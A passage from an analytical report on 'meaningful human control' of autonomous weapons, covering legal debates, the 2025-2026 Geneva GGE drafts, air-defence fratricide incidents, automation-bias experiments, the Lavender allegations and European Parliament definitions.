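However, "judgment" better describes what the operator lacks in the button search. The operator has a kind of control, since the munition cannot attack without approval, but has no basis for deciding whether to approve. Conversely, an officer can exercise judgement and then lose control, so there is good reason to require both, as the later Geneva drafts did with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

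### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that, without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seemed to settle the problem while everyone understood it differently. Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement little more than an empty box, although they thought its ambiguity had helped states with different views keep talking. Article 36 itself has described the phrase as a placeholder. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, published in October 2025, still found the concept relatively vague and contested among lawyers after more than a decade of discussion.

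The usual reply is that the law of armed conflict relies on open standards elsewhere. UNIDIR observed that treaties leave "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" undefined. The rule of proportionality has no formula for when civilian harm is excessive, yet commanders apply it and lawyers argue over the results.

International courts can also make a loosely defined standard more specific over time. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for crimes by the contras, rebels it had financed, trained and equipped in Nicaragua. The court asked whether the United States had "effective control" of the operations concerned and found that it did not, but did not explain what would have been enough. According to Human Rights Watch, the court added in a 2007 judgment on genocide that this control must extend to the particular operation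 during which the crimes took place. These cases concerned control over people, not weapons, but they show that courts can use "control" as a legal test before anyone has defined it fully.

The reply works for a general principle but is less convincing for a prohibition, because weapons designers need to know what they may build and cannot wait twenty years for a judgment. Human Rights Watch also suggests that a commander could be criminally liable for using a weapon without meaningful control, even if the attack was otherwise lawful. A court would need a much clearer rule to convict anyone fairly on that basis.

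Drafters can leave "control" undefined and still set precise limits. A 1907 Hague convention banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. The treaty did not define "control", but a naval officer could tell whether a mine complied. A rule for loitering munitions could similarly set a maximum search time, with a shorter one near towns.

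Some of the vagueness comes from the subject itself. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out that predictability is a matter of degree, so it is hard to draw a line between predictable and unpredictable weapons. They propose setting thresholds by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the risk a community will accept. This would make the reasoning more explicit, but states would still have to agree on how much risk to accept on behalf of civilians in other countries.

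### The comparison with older weapons

If meaningful human control requires full knowledge of the target area and a way to stop every attack, soldiers have rarely had it with any weapon, so its absence cannot explain what is new about autonomous ones. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to quickly suspend or abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that armies have fought without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling.

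This is a strong objection to that proposal but not to the idea as a whole. Article 36 asks for "adequate" information, accepts that some uncertainty is unavoidable, and links the need for intervention to how long a weapon operates. A stone flies for a few seconds towards a place that someone has chosen, but a munition that spends six hours looking for its own target creates a different problem, because the facts can change between the human decision and the impact.

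Newer conventional weapons are a closer comparison. Article 36 (2014) described sensor-fused weapons, which search a small area for a heat pattern, such as that of a combat vehicle's engine, and strike the first match. The commander keeps control mainly by choosing the area and relying on the search being short. A tractor or a school bus might still match the pattern, and the group found no public information on how manufacturers or armed forces had tested for this.

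The British Brimstone missile can also search for vehicles by itself, within an area its users choose. In Afghanistan, however, the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each attack until impact, and Britain added further means of human oversight. Armed forces have therefore sometimes demanded more control than their existing weapons provided.

Current practice helps show what control is feasible, but it is a poor upper limit on what a definition should require. Horowitz and Scharre argue that no definition is practical if it rules out weapons in uncontroversial use, which makes sense as a way to win states' support. But drafters who model a definition on today's control cannot discover that some of that control is inadequate. States have rejected familiar weapons before. Human Rights Watch notes that the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outlawed anti-personnel mines that a victim sets off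 but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control, and the presence of a human decision was a key difference.

### Whether existing law is enough

In March 2013 Alistair Burt, a British foreign office minister, said that existing humanitarian law was sufficient to regulate weapons that engage targets without further human intervention. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar school of thought, which treats meaningful human control only as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with the law. The opposing school treats it as a separate requirement and would outlaw a weapon without such control even if it could comply with every other rule. Horowitz and Scharre find three objections to such a weapon in the literature: nobody might be accountable for a malfunction, people should make moral decisions themselves, and a weapon can be lawful when it works but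 dangerous when it fails.

Article 36 makes a more legal argument. The rules on attacks are addressed to people, who must verify the target, weigh the expected harm and cancel the attack if necessary. A machine that recognises the heat of an armoured vehicle is carrying out a process that a commander took into account when judging the attack, not applying those rules itself. On this view, the law already implies that a person must judge each attack, and an explicit requirement would stop governments from weakening that duty by defining attacks ever more broadly.

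Governments do not all read the law this way. Boulanin and colleagues found that the law provides no general answer on what type and degree of human-machine interaction is necessary. Some states and experts think it only limits effects, so an army may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the expected results are lawful. Others believe it also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. The British doctrine note of 2011 was closer to the first reading, since it accepted attacks without human authorisation.

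The two readings can lead to different conclusions about the same radar mission. Suppose engineers built a munition that could recognise hospitals and estimate civilian harm as accurately as an experienced officer. The long search might then be lawful on the effects-based reading, even with nobody watching, but it would still be unlawful on the other reading because no person had judged that particular attack. Existing law applies to the mission but does not settle which reading is right. Governments that want a person to make the judgement would need to write that into a treaty, and more urgently as machines get better at recognising what they are about to hit.

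## Turning human control into rules, and how operators lose it

A government that wants people to judge attacks has to specify what those people must do. The GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, worked on this from 2024 to 2026, and its *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, proposes detailed measures. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep a weapon's use and effects lawful.

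### The measures in the December 2025 draft

The draft banned armed forces from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with humanitarian law for another reason, and from aiming any autonomous weapon at civilians. It also banned using one if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This last ban depends on the mission as well as the weapon. It would probably forbid sending a loitering munition over several towns for six hours, but would allow the same munition to search an empty desert for twenty minutes.

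For weapons that remained lawful, the draft listed measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and ethical considerations receive due regard.
- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
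- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, for example through learning during the mission.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself, or both.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

These measures leave governments a lot of discretion. The vehicle-hunting swarm in the test cases can't be called back, but it would still satisfy the measure on deactivation if each drone destroyed itself when its battery ran low. The draft also set no maximum number of hours, kilometres or attacks.

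The draft also covered preparation and accountability. It said states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias. States were to take the pre-deployment measures "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March 2026 session, asked the group to delete those words so that the measures could themselves become legal obligations. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several governments at that session also wanted binding language on human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life.

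### What limits on area and time achieve

Limits on a mission matter even if the weapon stays the same. Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy tanks in a district where civilians are still driving. The drone meets 200 vehicles that are not targets, and its software wrongly matches 0.5 per cent of such vehicles to its target profile. The expected number of wrong attacks is 200 × 0.005 = 1.

The army then cuts the search area to a quarter and the time to half. If the number of vehicles the drone meets falls in proportion, it meets 200 × ¼ × ½ = 25 of them, and the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.125. The chance of at least one wrong attack falls from about 63 per cent to about 12 per cent, assuming that the errors are independent. In practice they may not be, because a drone that mistakes one model of tractor for a tank may attack every tractor of that model.

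If a limit on the number of attacks means the drone needs new authorisation after each one, someone has a chance to notice the first mistake before the drone repeats it. A limit on target types can reduce the error rate itself, because software can probably distinguish a tank from a tractor more easily than a soldier's pickup truck from a farmer's.

But all these limits apply to a single mission. An army that sends a hundred drones on separate searches of the shorter kind would still make 12.5 wrong attacks on average.

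### What changed by September 2026

The chair turned the rolling text into a draft report. UNODA lists two versions, which went to states on 7 July and 3 September 2026. Because the chair added and removed text, the measures on control were in paragraph 36 in July, 37 on 3 September and 36 again on the last day.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the final session, lists the measures in the July version. The table shows the main provisions from December to the end of the talks.

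| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Final session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | Same order of words | "Control and human judgement" |
| Chain of command | Legal assessment by a person, with regard for ethics | Kept | Reference to ethics removed |
| Operating limits | Target types, duration, area, number of attacks | Kept | Chair proposed dropping the number of attacks |
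| Changes to the mission | No significant change without a person | Only a person may change targets and mission | Kept, as paragraph 36(d) |
| Deactivation | By a person or by the weapon itself | Kept | No cut reported |
| Military objects only | Included | Removed | ICRC proposed a stricter limit |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Kept, as paragraph 34 | Removed |
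| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not named | Added | Removed |

On 3 September, the chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, New Zealand, Cuba and Chile regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, a state that is not party to Additional Protocol I could accept the report and still build a weapon it could never lawfully use. Parties to the protocol must at least review weapons they develop or acquire.

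Delegates argued at length over the new order of "control" and "human judgement", in a debate that the United Nations transcribed. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control a weapon continuously. It said people might also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters and mission planning. The United Kingdom thought that human mechanisms were only some of the controls an armed force needs. Pakistan objected that if only "judgement" is described as human, readers might conclude that a machine can control itself. Human Rights Watch also wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

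A more important disagreement was about when people must make their judgement. The chair had suggested that they could control a weapon directly or indirectly, as long as they determined from the anticipated effects that its use would be lawful. Norway feared that, under this approach, a decision before launch would always be enough, even if circumstances changed. Building on an Irish proposal, it wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgements while the weapon operates.

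Singapore doubted that human intervention was feasible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Norway replied that it was not asking for constant control, only that someone be able to act on a judgement at the moment the law requires one. Norway's argument is convincing for a munition that circles for six hours, but Singapore has a point about a ship's gun. Drafters could satisfy both by requiring a way to intervene only for weapons that operate for longer than a set time.

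Israel wanted to delete the human determination, arguing that humanitarian law does not require one. The ICRC accepted that the law does not require people to control the weapon directly, but said it does require them to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were duties or suggestions. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to add "where appropriate". The ICRC considered all of them necessary and noted that they were already general, with no thresholds for area or time. Norway thought the chair's introductory sentence made the list neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan was willing to accept that compromise, arguing that if the list could not be made mandatory, it should not be made optional either.

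The chair's suggestions left out the reference to the number of attacks, apparently because "scale of operation" already covered it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked to restore it. Norway said that limiting the number of attacks before reauthorisation was a very practical way to keep a weapon's actions in line with its commander's intent. Human Rights Watch did not list the reference among the final cuts, but it may still have been left out.

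The requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable entered the text after December, and the ICRC linked it to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. On 3 September Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three qualities, and by the time of adoption all four were gone. A week later, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair told states that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. This requirement is weaker, because an operator may understand that a weapon behaves erratically.

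Human Rights Watch blames the United States and Russia for weakening the text. The American delegate had described most of the remaining work as technical, saying the text had to state legal principles accurately and distinguish them clearly from measures that are not law. That aim is reasonable for a document that countries with different treaty obligations must all accept, but the United States and Russia could have met it by marking predictability as a recommendation.

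The chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", a narrower reference that may still cover more than humanitarian law. The United States had proposed similar wording, which Norway understood to include human rights law where it applies in war. Including human rights law could matter in an occupied city, where soldiers may be fighting and policing at the same time.

The report creates no new legal duties, so its prohibitions bind states only as far as treaties or customary law already do. The ban on attacking civilians, for example, applies to armed forces whether or not they endorse the report. In a post on how the UN "bought time", the Lieber Institute concludes that the report does little more than restate existing humanitarian law. Measures such as a time limit may help a commander comply with that law, but the law does not set a specific number of hours.

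### The Red Cross's two additions

The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted any future treaty to go further. In a working paper, it proposed banning the development or use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted words also appear in the 1996 protocol's definition of a mine.

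The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger people the law protects, including civilians and wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. A sensor may recognise a human shape without recognising that the person is surrendering. The ICRC also sees a risk that police would use such weapons if armies developed them. This would probably conflict with human rights law, which allows force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them.

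This proposal goes beyond existing law, which allows attacks on enemy combatants. Armed forces could object that it would stop them from using an autonomous weapon against soldiers storming a base with no civilians nearby. But they would have to show that the weapon could recognise surrender during such an attack. The ban also leaves a large gap, since the vehicle-hunting swarm could still kill everyone inside a truck because its target profile represents vehicles.

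The second proposal would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bus that has carried soldiers may be back in civilian service when the weapon arrives, which is much less likely to happen with a warship.

The ICRC cites the December draft as a precedent, but that draft referred only to "military objects". A government could argue that this includes a bus carrying soldiers. The ICRC's wording is clearer and would permit the Harpy and the Phalanx but not a drone that targets pickup trucks. But it would not protect a hospital from an attack on the military radar next to it, so commanders would still need limits on area and time.

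The chair did not mention either addition when presenting the changes of 3 September. Human Rights Watch supported a ban on targeting people but thought the ban could wait for negotiations.

### How Türkiye and Russia read the duty of control

Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated that its references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also said that the references do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Norway and the ICRC agreed with the second point.

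Türkiye's reading of paragraph 36(d), on changes to the mission, leaves more room for abuse. Türkiye holds that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters that a person has already authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself. The rule then works only if those parameters are narrow. It makes sense to let a drone fly around a storm, but if a commander authorises it to attack "enemy equipment", it could switch from radars to trucks without technically changing its mission.

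Russia also accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but at the preparatory meeting in September its delegate said that states should decide on the "specific forms and methods". A government could then choose a two-second approval as its method, and other governments would have no agreed standard for calling it inadequate. They could still object to an unlawful attack, but only after it had happened.

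### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Even a strict duty of control assumes the person in charge can recognise a machine's mistake. During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system twice failed to spot such a mistake in time. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

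In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for these missiles were broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited what the crew knew about the surrounding airspace.

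The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but the training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. With about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and some 60 Patriot deployments, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere. The same arithmetic applies to the drone that meets 200 civilian vehicles. The board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays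 and training.

These investigations cover a handful of incidents in which several things went wrong together, so they cannot show how much operators' trust in the software contributed, but they are still a useful test of the Geneva measures. The battery that hit the Tornado belonged to a chain of command, stayed in one place and fired after its crew had decided to, so requiring these things would not have prevented the strike. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would not have helped either, since a Tornado is a military aircraft. The relevant measures are realistic testing, understandable interfaces and training that includes false alarms. The December draft recommended the first two, along with training in what a weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do, but it did not mention false alarms.

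### Air-defence operators as supervisors

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts asked whether the Patriot's problems were typical of air defence. They compiled public information on the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems and examined several well-known failures. They concluded that automation had gradually turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, who often had little time and a poor understanding of how the machine reached its result.

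Bode and Watts name three conditions for meaningful control over a specific attack. The operator must understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's assessment. They also warn that armed forces have come to treat a minimal human role as normal, which is another reason not to model a legal standard on current practice.

The study relies on public sources, which contain little about classified procedures. It also examines failures more closely than the many occasions when crews correctly held their fire, so it cannot provide an error rate. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group critical of armed drones, published it.

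Some air defence failures had a different cause. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The passengers might have survived if the crew had relied more on the system's data.

This supports the argument of CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, that rules focused on the person who pulls the trigger are too narrow to protect civilians. Drawing on battlefield experience, CNA recommends a "safety net" of good targeting practice, policy and testing that takes account of the context. It would judge these safeguards by whether they prevent mistaken attacks. That is a sensible test for safety, but it does not address the objection that only a person should decide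 to kill.

Training and better interfaces could help operators meet the three conditions, but neither gives them more time. Restrictions on the weapon's surroundings can be more effective. In January 2020 Iran left its airspace open to civilian flights while its air defences were on high alert, and one of its units shot down a Ukrainian airliner with 176 people on board. Closing the airspace would have kept the airliner away, whatever the operator believed. The December draft's limits on area and perimeter covered where a weapon may operate, but did not explicitly require states to keep civilians away from it.

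### Experiments on automation bias

Incidents cannot show how often people defer to a machine because too many other factors vary, but experiments can hold more of those factors constant. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants identified aircraft in a simulated task. After giving a first answer, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how they described the adviser and its testing.

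People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also affected their choices.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and nobody could die if they were wrong. Soldiers are trained and act under orders, which may make them either more careful or more deferential. The result still matters for the draft's measures on training and automation bias. A short course that mainly explains what an AI system can do might move operators from distrust to overconfidence. They also need practice with cases where the system is wrong.

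Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues tested decisions closer to combat in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with each answer at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answers in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

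The task was deliberately uncertain, and participants had no other information, so they had some reason to listen to a second opinion. A trained officer with several sources of intelligence might give way less often. Still, the experiments show that an approval step can make decisions worse than the person's own first judgement. A rule could address this by requiring operators to record their own assessment before they see the machine's. The December draft called for states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible" but did not specify how.

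On 3 September, the draft still included a provision on automation bias, and Peru spoke in support of it. The recommendation to make weapons explainable was already losing support, although an operator who can see why a machine chose a target is more likely to catch a mistake.

### Rapid approval of targets in Gaza

The most serious allegations that human control was only nominal concern the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* published an investigation of Lavender, an AI system that reportedly rated how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to armed groups. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

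One officer reported spending about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. According to the investigation, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

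The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify each target. Outsiders cannot easily test the military's account or the officers', because the system and its records are secret. The officers' testimony is detailed and broadly consistent, but the experience of six people may not reflect practice across the whole army.

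If the testimony is accurate, the human check could not have caught most of the errors, because confirming that a target is a man does not show that he is a fighter. A Lieber Institute post on "algorithmic friction" makes the general point that approval records a commander's authorisation but does not by itself show that the commander understood the recommendation.

None of the Geneva measures applies here, because Lavender recommended targets and people attacked them with other weapons. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not apply either. The existing duty to verify targets does apply, and the ICRC regards it as customary law that binds every state, including those that have not joined Additional Protocol I. An officer who checks only a target's sex when better evidence is available has not done everything feasible to verify the target.

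A more specific rule could require the person approving a target to examine the underlying evidence, and require commanders to measure how often approved targets turn out to be wrong. A minimum time for each decision would be easier to enforce but would achieve less on its own, because an officer who can see only the machine's rating cannot tell which of ten names is the mistake, even with twenty minutes to decide.

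## The European Parliament's definition

In 2018, the European Parliament, the EU's directly elected assembly, defined lethal autonomous weapons by the absence of *meaningful* human control. Under this definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on whether the person who approves an attack can actually judge it. A definition based on the absence of human intervention would exclude a weapon even if that person only clicked "approve" in a hurry. The Parliament has used different wording in other resolutions, and they do not all describe the same weapons.

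### How the wording changed

The European Parliament's *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014) mainly concerned unlawful killings by remotely piloted aircraft, but it also called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons "which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention". The *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) dealt specifically with autonomous weapons and defined LAWS as weapons "without meaningful human control" over two critical functions, "selecting and attacking individual targets".

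| Date and subject | Wording on human involvement | Main demand | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2014, armed drones | Strikes "without human intervention" | Ban on development, production and use | 534, 49, 10 |
| 12 September 2018, autonomous weapons | No "meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking individual targets | Talks on a binding treaty to prohibit LAWS | 566, 47, 73 |
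| 20 January 2021, civil and military AI | "Strict human control", with a person able to take over | EU strategy to prohibit LAWS; use only as a last resort | 364, 274, 52 |
| 22 January 2026, drones | "Human-in-the-loop principle" | International law and human control for new weapons | 483, 68, 76 |

The change from "intervention" to "meaningful control" brought some weapons into the definition and removed others. A munition that needs approval from an operator who sees only the message "target found" is outside the 2014 definition, because the operator intervenes, but inside the 2018 definition, because such approval is not meaningful control. A munition that searches a small, empty stretch of desert for twenty minutes and attacks a radar by itself is inside the 2014 definition but outside the 2018 one, since its search would count as meaningfully controlled under most accounts.

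In 2021 the European Parliament used the term LAWS in a way that does not fit its own 2018 definition. Its resolution that year, *Artificial intelligence*, called for harmonised definitions across the EU, including for military AI. According to Digital Watch's *European Parliament adopts report on civil and military uses of AI*, members held that LAWS should be a last resort and are lawful only under strict human control. But under the 2018 definition, a weapon under strict human control is not a LAWS. The term must have a wider meaning in the 2021 resolution, closer to "weapons that can act alone", where human control determines whether their use is lawful.

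That would be a sensible structure for a treaty, but the Parliament did not follow it consistently. According to Tigner's *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*, the Parliament asked in the same resolution for an EU strategy to prohibit LAWS. Readers have to work out from the context which LAWS the Parliament would ban and which it would allow as a last resort.

The 2021 text is stricter than the 2018 one about what happens after launch. It requires that a person be able to take over command at any time. This is impossible with a munition that has no radio link, so even the short desert search would not meet the requirement.

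### Drones and military AI since the invasion of Ukraine

The European Parliament's *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026) has more than 300 paragraphs, mostly about production, procurement and defence against Russian drones. It does not define LAWS or call for a ban on them. The term appears only in the preamble, in a reference to recommendations by the UN's disarmament office. Paragraph 180 calls on member states to apply a "human-in-the-loop principle to ensure meaningful human control over lethal force" when they develop and deploy new weapons, including drones with autonomous capabilities.

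Under a strict reading, that principle goes further than the 2018 definition by requiring a person to approve every lethal attack. But approval does not ensure meaningful control if the person has no information, and the Parliament did not specify what the person must know.

In paragraph 177, however, the Parliament stresses the strategic importance of AI, citing Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, and the technology that let the drones "autonomously identify and engage military targets". It encourages the European Defence Fund to keep supporting research on the autonomous operation and navigation of drones. Elsewhere it wants operators to train in "swarm tactics, counter-UAS and autonomous targeting" (UAS are unmanned aircraft systems). Two paragraphs after citing Ukraine's technology, it warns that fully autonomous drones could lead to swarm attacks and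 targeted assassinations.

These passages are compatible if people choose the targets and the drone only navigates to them, but they conflict if the drone also chooses whom to attack. Without a definition, member states can apply paragraph 180 narrowly and paragraph 177 broadly. The Parliament asked the Commission for a binding framework on military drone operations that would clarify rules of engagement and ethical safeguards, and this framework could include a definition.

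The annual report on defence policy, which the Parliament passed a day earlier by 395 votes to 197 with 70 abstentions, has a similar emphasis. In it, the European Parliament (2026) urges armed forces to learn from Ukraine's innovations, "especially as regards unmanned and autonomous systems", without attaching any condition about human control.

In a resolution of 12 November 2026 on AI and European integration, members called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), the resolution mainly concerns elections, public administration and fundamental rights. The proposed agreement could cover autonomous weapons, but the call, as reported, does not mention them. The 2018 definition therefore remains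 the Parliament's most precise one.

### The 2018 definition word by word

The definition depends on the relationship between the weapon and the people using it, and has no condition about intelligence. In the next recital (a numbered reason in the preamble), the Parliament says that countries and companies are reportedly developing LAWS that range from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines. A weapon with fixed software can therefore qualify, as can one that has no understanding of its commander's purpose.

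The word "without" leaves unclear whether control must be missing from the weapon's design or only from its use. The drone with two modes is designed so that an informed operator can choose every target, so it is not a LAWS if the definition covers only weapons that people cannot control. If the definition also covers weapons that people can control but don't, the drone becomes a LAWS when someone switches it to attack on its own.

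Evidence supports both readings. *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018) quotes the Parliament's call for control over critical functions "including during deployment", which suggests that having a control panel is not enough if nobody uses it. But the Parliament also wanted to prevent development and production, and an engineer has to know whether a weapon is permitted before anyone uses it. Drafters could meet both needs by banning weapons that cannot be under meaningful control and banning the use of any other weapon without such control.

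The resolution does not define "meaningful", so which weapons count as LAWS depends on which account of control a reader accepts. Far more weapons would count under Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default than under the criteria of the campaign group Article 36.

"Selecting and attacking" are the ICRC's two critical functions. Joining them with "and" narrows the class of weapons in a definition based on capability, but can widen it after "without". If people need control over both functions, losing control over either one makes the weapon a LAWS.

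If jamming cuts a drone's radio link and the drone keeps following the tank its operator selected, the operator can no longer stop the attack. The drone is then a LAWS if a weapon qualifies by lacking human control over either selecting or attacking the target, but not if it must lack control over both. The first reading protects people better, but it would also cover an ordinary missile that nobody can recall, unless choosing the target and launching the missile already count as control over the attack.

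The Parliament's phrase "individual targets" is stricter than the "individual attacks" in Article 36's original demand, because a commander can control an attack without choosing each thing it hits. Suppose a commander sends a weapon against a particular column of ten tanks and the weapon picks three. The commander controls the choice of the group, but arguably not of the individual targets, so the Parliament's definition could cover the weapon. Under the American directive, it would be semi-autonomous, and paragraph 25 of the 2026 Geneva report makes an exception for weapons sent against a specific group.

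A government could also argue that a swarm attacking a whole convoy has no individual targets, so the definition does not apply to it. This is a poor reading because it would exempt a weapon for attacking more targets at once. A drafter could rule it out by writing "each target or group of targets".

Although the term includes the word "lethal", the definition does not require a weapon to kill anyone. As worded, it covers a weapon that only destroys equipment, but a government could insist that "lethal" keeps its ordinary meaning.

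Elsewhere, the resolution uses looser wording in its passage on preventing development and production, where precision would have been most useful. Agence Europe's *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems* quotes it as weapons "lacking human control with regard to critical functions such as target selection and engagement". This wording omits "meaningful", so a government could say that any human control is sufficient. It also omits "individual", and "such as" leaves room for other functions, for example identifying a target.

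### Weapons in service and missile defence

The Parliament added that EU forces operated no LAWS at the time. The EU has no army, so "EU forces" presumably meant those of the member states. Under the Parliament's definition, the statement was true only if people had meaningful control over all the weapons those forces operated.

The Parliament's statement was at least debatable. Britain was still an EU member, and its Brimstone missile can search for vehicles by itself. The strict British rules for its use in Afghanistan probably kept it under meaningful control, but its design did not guarantee this. The statement therefore makes most sense if the definition concerns how a weapon is actually used. In that case, it described only how forces used their weapons in 2018, not how they might use the same weapons in a larger war.

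According to the resolution, LAWS do not include weapons specifically designed to defend a state's own platforms, forces and populations against fast-moving threats such as missiles, munitions and aircraft. One can try to derive this exclusion from the definition. The crew of a Phalanx gun decide when to switch it on, know what kind of object it will shoot at and can turn it off. Horowitz and Scharre would probably call that meaningful control.

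But the Parliament based the exclusion on what the weapon is *designed* to defend against, not on human control, so the exclusion would apply even if the crew left the gun running unsupervised. The statement therefore changes the definition only for badly supervised systems, which it exempts. It also has the weakness that Ireland saw in "designed to" during the Geneva talks.

The Parliament limited the exception by saying that human operators should decide whether to engage crewed aircraft. This safeguard is useful as long as the operators know that an aircraft is crewed, but the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado did not know that it was.

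Another recital excludes non-autonomous systems, including "automated" and remotely operated ones, but the resolution does not define "automated". A government could call a munition that follows fixed rules "automated", as Britain once did, even though the Parliament's list of LAWS starts with missiles that select targets.

### Compared with the national definitions

The Parliament's definition is broader than most national ones in that it requires almost nothing of the machine. The older British definition required a weapon to understand intent, China would ban only weapons that meet five conditions at once, and Russia leaves out munitions. Under the Parliament's definition, even a simple munition counts as an autonomous weapon if the people who launch it have no meaningful control. It still counts if it has a stop button, at least when the person holding the button cannot see what is happening.

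France's distinction between full and partial autonomy also depends on human involvement, but it requires less of it. France considers a weapon only partially autonomous if it stays within a framework set by its commanders. If that framework lets the weapon search for radars over several towns for six hours, its commanders hardly have meaningful control over each target, so the Parliament's definition covers it.

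The Parliament's definition can be broader than the American directive's in one respect and is narrower in another. If an operator accepts whatever target the software proposes, the Pentagon can treat the weapon as semi-autonomous, while the Parliament's word "meaningful" leaves room to dispute whether the operator has enough control. But the directive's definition of autonomous weapons covers every weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, even under good supervision, so it includes the Phalanx, which is not a LAWS under the Parliament's definition.

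Like other definitions that require a lack of human control, this one is so narrow that a treaty using it could not regulate weapons under human control. The owner of a loitering munition could declare that its officers were in control, and so escape any duties on testing, training or time limits that might have kept them in control. Paragraph 25 avoids this problem because its definition depends on what a weapon can do.

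### Votes and debates

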